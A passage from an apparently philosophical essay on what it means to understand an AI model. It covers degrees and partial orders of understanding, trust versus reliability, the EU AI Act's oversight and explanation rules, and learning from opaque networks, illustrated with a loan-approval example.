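Ana's understanding is shallow even though her letter contains a counterfactual, which belongs on the top rung of Pearl's ladder. The level depends on what she can do with the explanation, not on its type. Buschmeier and colleagues suggest testing for shallow comprehension by asking people to summarise, and Ana could summarise her letter perfectly. But the over-interpretation that Xuan and colleagues found suggests that repeating an explanation accurately is weak evidence that a person can do more with it.

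A claim of medium understanding has to specify the range of cases it covers and a score to beat. The broker's range is applicants with at least two years in their jobs. The broker may have a feel for who gets a loan without having worked out the formula, and would wrongly expect the lender to approve Ana. The lender approves 75% of applicants in the broker's range, so someone who always answered "approved" would be right three times out of four. The broker has to do clearly better than that on cases that aren't copies of earlier ones.

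Deep understanding has three parts, which need separate tests. The first is explaining a decision. The analyst can say why the lender refused Ana by pointing to the bar of 40 for people with less than two years in their jobs. The second is showing what would change the model's behaviour, which requires working out the effects of changing the rule as well as the application. The third is finding where the model fails, which also takes knowledge of the world. An analyst who knew the formula perfectly might still not notice that it treats the nurse who only changed wards as new to her job.

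*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets a similar standard for people who make safety decisions about the most advanced AI systems, who would have to show that they can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. Being able to challenge an account of a system is close to knowing where it fails. The paper describes how tests of these abilities could work but does not try them out, so it is unclear whether they would distinguish deep understanding from well-prepared answers.

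The three levels apply separately to each thing a person might understand about a model, so the analyst can understand the lender's rule deeply and know nothing about how the model was trained.

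## Whether levels of comprehension form a single order

Levels of understanding may not form a single order, because one person can predict a model's behavior better while another explains it better. Words like "shallow", "medium" and "deep" suggest that any two people can be ranked by understanding as they can by height, with one above the other or both equal. Whether they can depends on what makes one person's understanding better than another's.

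### Starting from the bottom, the top or neither

Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, distinguishes three strategies for dealing with degrees of understanding:

- *Build up from the minimum.* Grimm describes the least that counts as understanding, and then how people can improve on it.
- *Measure the distance from the maximum.* Kelp and Khalifa describe the best possible understanding and treat lower degrees as approximations to it.
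- *Score degrees directly.* For the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, the degree depends on how accurately a person represents something and what good inferences they can make about it.

According to *Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm, 2015), understanding requires at least a reliable grasp of how some things depend on others. Understanding why a cup spilled requires grasping very few such relations, while understanding the US House of Representatives requires grasping many more, such as what has to happen before a bill becomes law. Grimm considers this a difference of degree, which suggests a simple scale on which understanding improves with the number of relations a person grasps.

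Baumberger objects that this scale doesn't extend to the "reflective" understanding that Grimm describes as better. Grimm's minimum is low enough for young children and higher animals to meet, but reflective understanding requires people to put the relations into words. A chimpanzee could grasp more and more relations without ever doing that, so it is unclear why reflective understanding is better understanding rather than understanding combined with something else. Grimm could add the ability to put relations into words to the minimum, but then young children wouldn't count as understanding anything.

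Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, also thinks starting from a minimum is a mistake, because philosophers who do so tend to set it too high. Kelp starts with someone who knows everything about a phenomenon and whose knowledge is as well connected as possible. The closer people come to this, the better they understand the phenomenon. The knowledge has to be connected because otherwise someone who had merely memorised every fact about a fire would count as understanding it perfectly.

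Baumberger prefers to score degrees of understanding directly, partly because the best possible understanding may differ in kind between contexts. Kvanvig, for example, argues that people can understand some things that have no explanation. If so, the best understanding of those things can't be a matter of knowing the best explanation.

### Grasping more of the explanation

Baumberger groups Khalifa with Kelp, but Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) starts from minimal understanding and comparisons between people, and derives the ideal from them. People have minimal understanding of why something is so if they have an approximately true belief about what explains it. Ana has minimal understanding, since she correctly believes that the lender refused her because her income fell short of 64.

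Khalifa's comparisons all have the same form. Other things being equal, one person has a better understanding than another of why something is so if and only if the first person has minimal understanding plus X, where X is whatever improves understanding. One candidate for X is a more complete grasp of the *explanatory nexus*, Khalifa's name for all the correct explanations of a fact together with the relations between them.

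The nexus of Ana's refusal includes her income, her debt, her short time in the job, and how the lender's rule combines these factors. Someone who thought the rule tested each factor separately would grasp less of the nexus than the lender's analyst does. For Khalifa, grasping the nexus also includes knowing which explanations are better. For example, oxygen is relevant to every fire but is rarely the best explanation of one.

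Khalifa derives a definition of ideal understanding from these comparisons. A person ideally understands why something is so if it is logically impossible for anyone to understand it better.

In an earlier paper, Khalifa had identified the ideal with knowing a correct and good explanation. Kelp objected with the example of a student whose teacher says that an object's acceleration in free fall doesn't depend on its mass, and gives the correct explanation. The student then hears the rival view that heavier objects fall faster, and can't tell which to believe. Later, the student learns of Galileo's thought experiment, in which someone ties a light object to a heavy one. If heavier objects fell faster, the light object would slow the heavy one down, but the pair would also have to fall faster than either object alone, because it is heavier. The student can now reject the rival view and understands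 the matter better, despite having known the correct explanation all along. The account in Khalifa's book can accommodate this because it adds a second principle, that other things being equal, people understand better if their grasp of the nexus is more like scientific knowledge. Such knowledge involves having weighed the alternatives.

### Knowing everything another person knows, and more

Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, makes one kind of comparison precise. Write β for a person's beliefs about a subject, κ for the part of their knowledge that affects how well they understand it, and γ for the ways in which the pieces of that knowledge support one another. Person 1 understands the subject better than person 2 if:

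β₂ ⊆ β₁, κ₂ ⊂ κ₁ and γ₂ ⊆ γ₁

In words, person 1 has all of person 2's beliefs, knowledge and connections, and knows something more.

Kelp applies this to three people with views about the same biological phenomenon. The first is a biologist who knows everything about it. The second is a biologist whose careful research has established part of what the first knows. The third is the founder of a sect who made up a theory and data to suit it, and by coincidence ended up with exactly the second biologist's beliefs. The principle ranks their understanding in that order, with the founder last because the founder's beliefs aren't knowledge. Kelp argues that Kvanvig's account wrongly puts the second biologist and the founder level, because on that account understanding depends only on how coherent and informative their beliefs are.

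The principle leaves many pairs of people unranked, including some that are easy to rank. Suppose Ana wrongly concludes from her letter that income was the most important factor in her refusal. The analyst doesn't share this belief, and so doesn't have all of Ana's beliefs, as the principle requires for ranking the analyst above her. Dropping this condition would fix the problem, but then someone with many false beliefs could outrank a person who knew one fact less and had made no mistakes. Kelp acknowledges that the principle is far from a full account of degrees of understanding.

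### Dimensions of understanding

Kelp describes perfect understanding along two dimensions, how comprehensive a person's knowledge is and how well connected it is. Kelp tentatively suggests that comprehensiveness measures the breadth of understanding and connectedness measures its depth, and notes that people can approach perfect understanding by different routes.

Baumberger has three dimensions, which apply to whatever theory or other account a person uses to understand something.

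| Dimension | What it measures | Someone who does badly on it |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | How well the person can use the account to answer questions | An applicant who has the lender's whole rule but can't work with a formula |
| Fit with the facts | How well the account matches its subject in the respects that matter | Someone who relies on a surrogate that leaves out job length |
| Justification | How good the person's reasons are for relying on the account | Someone who guessed the rule and happened to be right |

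Baumberger also requires people to be committed to the account, meaning disposed to use it. An applicant who reads the rule but never uses it, because she thinks the lender is lying, doesn't understand the model through that rule. Commitment is a condition rather than a dimension of understanding, since stronger commitment beyond a sufficient level doesn't improve understanding.

Better fit with the facts can improve understanding even if predictions stay the same. Baumberger gives the example of newer climate models, which include the carbon and sulphur cycles, whereas older ones mostly took greenhouse gas concentrations as given. Other things being equal, the newer models give scientists a better understanding of climate change, but they don't necessarily predict it better in the near term.

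Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, criticise both Kelp's and Khalifa's accounts of maximal understanding. They accept Kelp's framework but find it too general and too far from scientific practice, since it doesn't explain how a scientist could get comprehensive knowledge or what a theory must be like to provide it. They also think that people's knowledge of a phenomenon should fit their other beliefs, such as those about other scientific theories, and that neither Kelp nor Khalifa says enough about this. Khalifa's ideal is, roughly, "maximally scientific knowledge" of a complete nexus, and they find it unclear what "maximally" adds. They also report the criticism that Khalifa neglects scientists' practical skills.

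Their own account of the ideal has five conditions: accurate representation, intelligibility, truth, reasonable endorsement, and fit with the person's other beliefs. They describe an ideal so that they can set aside who is trying to understand and for what purpose. That makes sense for an ideal, but we have to consider those questions when comparing two people who fall short of it.

Adding dimensions makes it harder to rank people. If the dimensions were independent and nobody tied, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people is ahead on every dimension would be 1 in 2 with two dimensions, 1 in 4 with three, and 1 in 16 with five. Real dimensions are probably not independent. Buschmeier and colleagues, for example, expect a person's knowledge of facts and practical know-how to grow together, which would make clear rankings more common.

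### Partial orders and dominance

A *partial order* ranks some pairs of items but not others. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C. A *total order*, such as the order of numbers by size, ranks every pair.

Scores on several dimensions naturally give a partial order. One person *dominates* another if the first scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Two people are *incomparable* if each scores higher than the other on some dimension.

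Khalifa makes the same distinction. Susan, a leading atmospheric physicist, "strictly dominates" her first-year student Bill in understanding why the sky is blue. But suppose one person has a more accurate explanation and another has a firmer grasp of the evidence. Khalifa's schema doesn't apply to them because it requires other things to be equal, and there may be no clear way to tell who understands better.

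Suppose three people have studied the lender's model and been tested on it, with invented scores. P has seen thousands of verdicts and has a feel for them, but can't state the rule. Q can state the rule but often misapplies it. R can state the rule and applies it carefully.

| Person | Share of new cases predicted correctly | Can state the rule (1 = yes, 0 = no) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0 |
| Q | 0.80 | 1 |
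| R | 0.95 | 1 |

R dominates P, because they predict equally well and only R can state the rule. R also dominates Q, because both can state the rule and R predicts better. P and Q are incomparable.

Being incomparable is different from being equal. If P and Q were equal, any improvement by P would put P ahead. But if the accuracy of P's predictions rises from 95% to 96%, P still can't state the rule, so P and Q remain incomparable.

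A partial order can also put more than one person at the top. If R left, P and Q would each have the best understanding, in the sense that nobody's was better. Khalifa's definition of the ideal has the same form, and it picks out a single ideal only if someone could in principle do as well as possible on every dimension at once. That may be logically possible, but people often can't do it. With a very large network, one person may have a fully accurate account that they can barely use, and another may have a simplified account that they use well.

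### Real cases like P and Q

Baumberger discusses a similar pair from the history of astronomy. In the sixteenth century, an astronomer who followed Ptolemy could predict the planets' positions better than a follower of Copernicus, who correctly put the sun at the centre. Wilkenfeld finds it implausible that the Ptolemaic astronomer understood the planets' motion better, while de Regt and Gijsbers accept that conclusion. Baumberger imagines a moment when both theories predicted equally well and were equally easy to use, and judges that the Copernican would then have understood better. This seems right, but the Copernican in the imaginary case has the truer theory and is no worse off in any other respect, so it doesn't settle the original case, where the Ptolemaic astronomer predicted better.

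Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), give an example in which the ones who might understand are computer systems. One system, LOOK-UP, stores a table of how far an object fell in various lengths of time. The other, EQUATION, calculates the distance d from the time t and the acceleration due to gravity g:

d = ½ × g × t²

The formula ignores air friction, so EQUATION gets 76% of a test right, compared with 83% for LOOK-UP. People who equate understanding with good performance will say LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while those who equate it with having the right internal model, and treat performance only as evidence of that, will favour EQUATION.

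The same disagreement could arise over P and Q. If understanding a model is simply the ability to predict it, stating the rule doesn't count and P is ahead. If predictions are only evidence that a person has the rule in mind, Q is ahead, because stating the rule shows this directly. Either view ranks P and Q on one dimension. Only people who think both abilities are part of understanding have to weigh them against each other.

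### Adding up the scores

In *Understanding Attribution*, Morales Carbonell describes how to compare people by a weighted sum of their scores, for example on scope (how much they grasp) and intensity (how firmly they grasp it). In this example, "understands more" compares scope alone, while "understands better" compares the weighted sum. One person can therefore understand more than another without understanding better, which is why Morales Carbonell thinks it misleading to speak of *the* degree of someone's understanding.

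For P and Q, let w be the weight of prediction and 1 − w the weight of stating the rule:

P's total = 0.95w

Q's total = 0.80w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.20w

P has the higher total only if 0.95w > 1 − 0.20w, so w must be more than 1/1.15, or about 87%. With equal weights, P gets 0.475 and Q gets 0.90.

This figure depends on how the researcher scores predictions. Someone who answered "approved" for every applicant would be right 65% of the time, so a researcher might score 65% accuracy as 0 and 100% as 1. P would then score 0.86 for prediction and Q 0.43, and P would rank above Q overall if prediction carried more than 70% of the weight. A researcher who gave it 80% would rank Q above P on the original scale and P above Q on the new one. R would still dominate both, because dominance depends only on who does better on each dimension, which rescaling does not change.

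### What would justify a weight

The task can sometimes determine the weight. Suppose the lender wants to put P or Q on its help desk, where customers ask either "Will I get a loan?" or "What is the rule?" If nine of every ten questions are of the first kind, P would answer 8.55 correctly on average and Q 8.2. If eight are of the first kind, P would answer 7.6 correctly and Q 8.4. The weight of prediction is the share of questions that ask for one, provided that all mistakes are equally bad. If misstating the rule could lead to a lawsuit, the lender should give more weight to stating it correctly.

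This ranking applies to P and Q as help desk staff. An auditor's office would receive different questions and might rank P and Q the other way round. Neither ranking would be correct for their understanding in general. Morales Carbonell goes further and argues that the task determines which dimensions count, as well as how much each one counts.

Baumberger gives similar examples from climate science. A model's closeness to the real climate can matter more than how easy the model is to grasp when the aim is to project regional climate reliably, while ease often matters more in teaching. Baumberger doubts that anyone could state exact weights that hold in every context, and would set them using people's judgements about who understands better in particular cases. This looks circular, because the same judgements would also be used to show that the weights are right. Baumberger replies that researchers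 can use some judgements to set the weights and others to test them, as they do with data. This answers the circularity objection, but the method also needs people to agree in their judgements, and philosophers disagree about the Ptolemaic astronomer.

Weights can also count the same ability twice. Knowing a rule is valuable partly because it helps people predict cases unlike those they have seen. Suppose the lender lowers its higher bar from 40 to 30 and tells everyone. Q can put the new number into the rule, but P has to develop a new feel for the verdicts. If P's accuracy on new cases fell to 75% and Q's stayed at 80%, their averages over both tests would be 85% and 80%. The prediction score would then already include some of the benefit of knowing the rule. A researcher who gave stating the rule a large weight because it helps in new situations should reduce that weight after adding a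 test of new situations.

### Whether shallow, medium and deep are steps

The three working levels form a single order only if everyone who reaches one level can also do what the lower ones require. Speith and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities in their pyramid don't always follow such an order. A person who knows little about the field where a system is used may be able to explain an output but not assess whether it was appropriate, even though explaining is two levels higher. In the case of the nurse who changed wards, an engineer might explain the refusal without suspecting a mistake, while a loan officer might suspect a mistake without being able to explain the refusal.

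This is a problem for deep understanding in particular, which requires a person to say both why the model behaves as it does and where it fails. The engineer can explain the behavior and the loan officer may be able to identify some of the failures, so neither fully qualifies and neither ranks above the other.

The steps between the levels can be checked in the same way:

- *Deep understanding includes shallow understanding.* Anyone who can say why a model behaves as it does can also repeat an explanation of it.
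- *Medium understanding doesn't include shallow understanding.* P predicts very well but has no explanation to repeat.
- *Deep understanding doesn't include medium understanding.* Suppose Q can also say what would change the model's behaviour and where it fails. If the pass mark for prediction is 90%, Q meets the description of deep understanding but not of medium understanding.

P can easily close their gap by reading one of the lender's letters. Closing Q's gap may take practice, and in some subjects no amount of practice would be enough. Baumberger's example of good understanding is a climate scientist who can explain how the parts of a climate model work together. Nobody can solve the model's equations by hand, so the scientist has to run the model on a computer to find out what it predicts. The scientist would fail a prediction test without a computer, but if the test allowed people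 to run the model, someone who only knew which button to press could also pass.

Mismatches of both kinds occurred in Baer and colleagues' experiment with wavy lines, so a researcher who sorts people into three levels needs a rule for handling them. One option is to assign each person the highest level whose description they meet. This ranks Q, at deep, above P, at medium. Another is to go up the levels in order and stop at the first one a person fails. P then has no level, and Q is shallow, the same level as Ana with her one letter. Both rules turn a partial order into a single ranking, and the second places Ana above P, who can predict 95% of the lender's decisions.

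A looser definition doesn't require levels of comprehension to form a single order. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which builds on the abilities that Speith and colleagues describe, holds that a person understands something if and only if they have at least one of the relevant abilities. P and Q would both understand the lender's model, even if they had no ability in common. But so would Ana, and the definition doesn't show how her understanding differs from theirs.

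Researchers can keep more information by reporting each test result separately. They can still use "shallow", "medium" and "deep" for people who pass the tests in order, as R does if R can also say where the model fails and what would change its behaviour. They would report that P predicts accurately but gives no explanation, and that Q explains the model well but predicts less accurately.

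## When a user needs a reliable tool and when a user needs to understand it

Many people drive for years knowing little more about why the car moves than that pressing the pedal makes it go. Khalifa, using himself as an example, considers this enough for driving in Vermont but not for repairing a car. He understands why his car moves by the standards of driving, but not by the standards of car repair, which his mechanic meets.

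Khalifa builds this into a definition of *outright* understanding, which is what people claim when they simply say that someone understands something. In a given context, a person understands why something is so if and only if they have at least minimal understanding of it and come close enough to ideal understanding for that context. The same person, with the same knowledge, can therefore understand something in one context but not in another. A context can set a higher standard than the minimum but not a lower one. A passenger who thinks the steering wheel powers the car does not understand why the car moves, whatever the context.

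Khalifa doesn't give a general rule for how close is close enough. The driver can get by with so little understanding partly because mechanics exist, and would need much more if the car broke down in a desert. Judging whether someone is close enough also requires a way to measure their distance from the ideal. When one person predicts a model's behavior better and another explains it better, we have to say which ability the context requires.

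### The case for settling for reliability

Medicine has many reliable tools that their users don't understand. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that they prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully knowing why it works. London argues that we should likewise require proof that medical AI is accurate, and that it is a mistake to demand explanations if doing so makes the AI less accurate. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) gives the example of patients with pacemakers, who check their own pulse at first and gradually learn to trust the device.

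Even Páez, who generally wants more than reliability, accepts that users of a film recommender may be satisfied with good suggestions. A bad film wastes only an evening, so finding out how the recommender works isn't worth the effort.

Maya Krishnan objects more generally to treating understanding as a goal. According to Speith and colleagues, she considers terms like "explainability" so hard to define that they cause more problems than they solve. In her view, if people want fair AI systems, researchers should work on fairness directly. Speith and colleagues reply that a system can be fair without anyone being able to tell, and that people need some understanding of the system to find out. That is true, but they may not need much. For example, a lender can compare its refusal rates for men and women without knowing how its model works.

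### Shen's argument about trust

Shen argues most explicitly that people can trust a model without understanding how it works. In Shen's account, people trust a model to fulfil a "contract", which states the cases the model will face, how to measure its performance and what counts as success. The lender's contract might be that no more than 3% of next year's borrowers default. Shen defines a model's trustworthiness as the probability that it will fulfil its contract, given the evidence about its behaviour.

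Shen distinguishes four levels of access to a model.

| Level | What the person can do | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know the model exists | An applicant who thinks a clerk made the decision |
| 1 | See some inputs and outputs | Ana, with her letter |
| 2 | Run the model at will, without seeing inside | A tester who can enter any application |
| 3 | Run the model and see how it works | The lender's analyst |

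The main argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a model fulfils its contract depends only on how it behaves.
2. Someone who can run a model at will can test its behaviour on any data and by any measure.
3. So being able to run a model at will is sufficient for evaluating whether to trust it.
4. People can run a model at will without understanding its workings.
5. So understanding its workings isn't necessary for evaluating whether to trust it.

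Shen adds that on many real problems, studying a model's workings isn't enough, and people also have to run it. Programmers test complicated code even after reading it carefully, and regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users that some code might have bugs because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

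The paper's full title omits "on many real problems" and describes running a model as necessary without qualification. The lender's original rule is a counterexample, because anyone who reads it can work out every decision by hand. Shen accepts that reading may be enough for simple models.

### Rare inputs and changed conditions

The second step of Shen's argument is the weakest, because someone with unlimited access to a model may still lack the data to test it.

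Suppose the lender's network refuses anyone with a debt of exactly zero, because the training data used zero for missing entries. If only one applicant in 1,000 has no debt, a tester who runs 500 randomly chosen applications has a 61% chance of seeing none from such an applicant. The tester would need about 3,000 applications for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to notice that a single refusal was odd. Someone who thought to try a rich applicant with no debt would find the fault in one run.

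Testing every combination of inputs is feasible only for small models. If income goes up to 200, debt up to 100 and years in a job up to 40, all in whole numbers, the lender's model has about 830,000 possible combinations, which a computer could easily check. A model with 30 inputs that each take ten values has 10³⁰ combinations. At a billion runs per second, checking them all would take about 30 trillion years.

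Shen acknowledges that testing can take enormous effort, and that insight into how a model works can reduce the data people need, especially for finding its limitations. For example, researchers found that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Before collecting any pictures of the sauce without a spoon, they could expect the classifier to fail on them.

Changed conditions are harder to test because the relevant data may not exist yet. Some early medical models performed well at one hospital, and people wrongly concluded that they would work at another. Shen faults that conclusion because the evidence supported only a claim about the first hospital. Shen is right, but doctors at the second hospital still don't know whether to trust the models.

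Knowing how a model works can help here. Suppose all prices, wages and debts double. Ana now has an income of 100 and a debt of 24, so her score is 100 − 48 = 52, and the lender approves her although she is no better off. An analyst who knows that the lender compares the score with fixed sums of money can predict this. A tester could discover it by doubling the numbers in old applications, but would need a reason to try. Neither can tell from the model alone whether people in new jobs will repay their loans in the next recession.

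Running the model also doesn't show whether its answers are right. If the tester enters Ana's application, the model returns a refusal, but the lender will never learn whether she would have repaid.

Shen's conclusion therefore holds when users have plenty of evidence of how a tool performs in the conditions where they use it. When they don't, combining testing with understanding works better, as it did when researchers found that the COVID-19 networks relied on X-ray markers.

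Users of a reliable tool also need to know when not to rely on it. Shen mentions Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed after an altimeter failed and the pilots continued to rely on the autopilot. The pilots needed to recognise that they could no longer depend on the autopilot, but they didn't need to know how to build one. Explanations don't always make people more cautious. In one study Shen cites, people who knew why an automated system had made mistakes trusted it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

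### Where reliability is not enough

Páez gives three reasons why functional understanding, which leaves out a model's workings, is not enough. Past accuracy doesn't show that a model will work on different data. Explanations that aim only at functional understanding are likely to cater to users' preferences and oversimplify. And when a model makes a harmful decision, its record of accuracy doesn't show who is to blame.

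The first reason is good, although even someone who knows how a model works may not know whether it will keep working. The second reason applies to more than functional explanations. Páez recommends surrogate models as a way to understand a model more deeply, but admits that they can also make people falsely confident that they understand it.

The third reason is the most convincing. Suppose the network's fault causes the lender to refuse someone with no debt, who then loses a house. The person responsible could be a clerk who typed a zero by mistake, the team that used zeros for missing entries, or a manager who skipped the tests. The network could be 98% accurate in any of these cases. To assign responsibility, investigators have to find out why the network refused this person. They may not need to know how the whole network works, and they could blame the manager for skipping the tests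 without looking inside the network.

Shen argues that developers can repair a model without understanding how it works. They find faults by running it, then change the training data, the training goal or the design and see whether it improves. Shen also describes a procedure that improves models by searching randomly through possible designs. A driver could similarly replace one part of a car after another until it started. This works if each attempt takes little effort and a test shows when one has succeeded. But collecting more data won't correct the fault in the lender's model if the new data also use zeros for missing entries.

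People who want to contest a decision have a different problem, because they aren't the tool's users. Shen separates trusting a tool from trusting someone else who uses it. A country may be confident that its rival's nuclear weapons work and still not trust the rival with them. A model can be reliable for the lender without serving Ana. If 120 of the 150 newer employees the lender refused would have repaid, the lender's record of defaults would look just as good. Ana can't use that record to challenge the two-year rule, and she can't challenge the rule at all unless she knows it exists.

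### What different people need from one hiring system

Speith and colleagues describe an AI system that ranks job applicants using their résumés and test results. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. April applies and is rejected. What each person needs to understand depends on what they have to do.

| Person and aim | What the person has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| April wants an interview next time. | Work out which changes to her application would improve her rank |
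| April wants to know whether the rejection was unfair. | Judge what led to it, including any influence of attributes such as sex or race |
| The manager wants to follow the ranking. | Recognise that "10" means tenth place |
| The manager has to answer for the decision. | Explain how the system uses applicants' information and why April was rejected |
| Sam, an outside auditor, checks whether the system is fair. | Assess its results for different groups and predict whether they will stay fair |
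| A developer has to correct an unfair system. | Change how it processes applications |

Speith and colleagues distinguish six abilities, and following the ranking takes only the most basic one, recognising. A careers consultant who has seen many of the system's rankings might also predict that it will favour April, without knowing how it works. Reliability and some experience are enough for both the person following the ranking and the consultant.

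The manager's needs change once someone asks for a justification. Speith and colleagues draw on Kate Vredenburgh's idea of *informed self-advocacy*, which includes being able to pursue one's goals within a system of rules and hold decision-makers to account. To hold the company to account, April needs to know which criteria counted against her and whether they were good ones. A feature attribution might show that the system marked her down for a gap in employment, but it can't show that a gap is a good reason to reject someone, so the manager has to defend that criterion.

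April also can't tell from her own case whether the system treats women worse than men, but Sam can find out by comparing groups. If the system recommends 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 equally qualified women, Sam can see the difference without knowing how the system works. Predicting whether it will be fair to next year's applicants is harder, for the same reasons the lender's tester couldn't be sure about changed conditions.

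No single person needs all of these abilities. April can rely on Sam's audit as the driver relies on the mechanic, if Sam is competent, has access to the system and will tell her what he finds. If nobody has the auditor's or the developer's abilities, April's only protection is a good record.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that can put a system in this class, including filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act treats the people who oversee a system differently from the people affected by the system's decisions.

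Article 14 concerns oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated outputs;
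- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

This requires more than the driver's ability to use the pedal but less than the mechanic's knowledge. The hiring manager would have to know when the ranking is likely to be wrong, but not necessarily how the system computes it.

Article 86 gives people like April a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right has exceptions, and it applies only where EU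 law doesn't already provide it.

If these rules covered Ana's lender, her original letter would probably not be enough, since it doesn't mention the model or her time in the job. The lender could write instead: "Our model weighs income against debt and requires a higher score from people with less than two years in their job. You scored 26 and needed 40." If the model were a large network, the lender would have to simplify the explanation. Article 86 doesn't specify how faithful the simplification must be or require anyone to check whether the recipient has understood it.

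The two articles have different timetables, and as of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14. Those sections will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026), to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

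Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Steptoe notes that the amendment keeps any date it doesn't specifically change. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027, so it is unclear whether applicants can use the right before then.

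One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the first of these, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development, so companies have little official guidance on what "properly understand" means in practice.

### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can learn about the world from an opaque model if they have enough evidence connecting it to what it represents. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

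Her first example is a model that anyone can understand, a simulation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. People can run it with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays where it is if just 30% of its neighbours are its own kind. The simulation shows how people's preferences alone could segregate a city, but not that this happened in any real city. For that, researchers needed evidence about where people actually want to live, and they found some only about 20 years later.

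Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | What it does | Evidence linking it to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | Separates images of skin cancer from images of healthy moles | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer. |
| Deep Patient | Predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records | Partial: the records are medically relevant, but the network may follow doctors' habits as well as diseases. |
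| Face classifier | Predicts from photographs whether people identify as gay or straight | Weak: the network uses cultural features such as grooming. |

Deep Patient was trained on the records of over 700,000 patients and predicted disease more accurately than competing models. Yet it had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. According to the paper, this may be because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test said little about who would develop it. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

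The face classifier was also accurate. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Sullivan replies that grooming and the conventions of dating photographs have nothing to do with those hormones, and that other evidence counts against the theory. The network shows that photographs can be used to predict how people identify, but it doesn't explain why people have the orientation they do.

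Since the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity explains why they provide different amounts of understanding. The comparison shows that evidence linking a model to the phenomenon matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Opacity may also cause uncertainty about the link. Schelling's model explicitly assumes that people move when too few of their neighbours are like them, so researchers could test that idea. With Deep Patient, they first have to find out which patterns the network uses. Sullivan partly allows for this. She accepts that people would learn little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs, and she recommends methods such as saliency maps for checking roughly what a network responds to.

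Beisbart replied in 2025, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, with a more specific case. Scientists train a network without building in much knowledge of the subject, and the network correctly predicts some event. Beisbart holds that to understand why the event happened, the scientists would need a correct explanation, good reason to accept it, and the ability to reason with it.

One of Beisbart's examples is a set of 32 networks that predict the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their developers used hardly any scientific knowledge about weather. Beisbart reconstructs a network's prediction as an argument:

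1. At the start, temperature, pressure and so on had certain values.
2. Later values depend on these in the way the network calculates.
3. So the later values will be the ones the network gives.

Erasmus and colleagues would say that such a calculation explains the network's output, but it may not explain the storm. The second premise doesn't mention a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism. The network's calculation may contain one of these in some form, but scientists typically can't tell, so they can't accept the explanation or reason with it even if it is there. Conventional weather simulations don't have this problem, because their developers build in the equations that govern moving fluids.

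In an apparent counterexample, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on observations of the solar system and then showed that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws.

Beisbart allows that scientists can accept an explanation in a weaker sense, by trusting that the network contains one. This is like trusting that your friend Berta knows where the party is when you don't. Such trust may be reasonable, but the scientists still don't have the explanation, just as you still need Berta to tell you the address.

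The two philosophers disagree less than it seems. Beisbart accepts that scientists can use networks to gather explanatory information as part of a longer investigation, and Sullivan thinks Deep Patient's patterns need further research, such as clinical trials, before they can explain disease. A forecaster who only has to warn people about a storm can use a reliable network without knowing what it has learned about the weather, but a meteorologist who wants to use the network to explain why the storm formed has to find that out.

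## What can be understood from a network's internal mechanisms

A meteorologist can look inside a network to find out what it has learned about storms. This approach is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. A list of weights doesn't show which weights work together or what they do, so researchers look for larger parts. A *feature* is a property that the network's internal activity encodes, such as a curve in an image. A *circuit* is a group of connected features that together perform a task.

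### Finding the parts and testing them

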